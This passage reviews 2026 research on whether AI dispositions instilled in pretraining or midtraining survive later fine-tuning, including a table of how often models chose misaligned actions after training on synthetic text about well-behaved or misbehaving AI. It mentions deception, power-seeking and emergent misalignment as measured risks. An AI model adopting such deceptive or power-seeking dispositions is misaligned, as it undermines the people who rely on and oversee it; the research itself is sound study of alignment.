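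The strongest evidence that broad dispositions can last comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. For some models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations, while for others the systems in these documents behaved badly. The researchers then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning, on more than 2 million conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation.

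The test questions offered a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary web text. After fine-tuning, the figures were 9% and 34% when a system prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Most of the difference survived a large amount of later training.

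Bad dispositions did not behave in the same way. The table shows how often other models chose the misaligned action, without that system prompt.

| Text about AI | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI in the final stage only | 67% | 45% |

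The model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout pretraining ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. A model given the text only in the last 9% of training started 22 percentage points above the one trained on ordinary text and was still 10 points above it at the end.

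The amount of data does not easily explain this result. The model given text about misaligned AI throughout training was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of it, while the other was trained on 0.5 billion. The smaller amount, placed later, had a larger and longer-lasting effect.

Two other studies test whether late additions like this survive further training. Some developers now train models on synthetic documents about how they should behave, in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning known as midtraining. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two 32-billion-parameter models, both fine-tuned for the desired behaviour but only one midtrained first. After further training on unrelated data, the behaviour eroded much less in the midtrained model, though this result came from a single run. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes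 mixed results across the field. The effects of midtraining survived reinforcement learning in one study but tended to disappear during training for reasoning in another.

Coverage could also explain much of the persistence that Tice and colleagues found. They asked about risks such as deception and power-seeking, but the safety examples in their fine-tuning mostly covered toxic content and dangerous user requests, so this training did little to oppose the dispositions they were measuring. They did not try fine-tuning aimed at the risks they asked about, or the large-scale reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

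The dispositions may also have been narrower than they appear. The extra documents closely resembled the test questions and barely changed the models' scores on a standard test of general personality traits. Stories about kind and steadfast AI companions had much less effect on the models' answers to the test questions. A good start in pretraining also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment when the researchers later fine-tuned them on a narrow set of bad examples.
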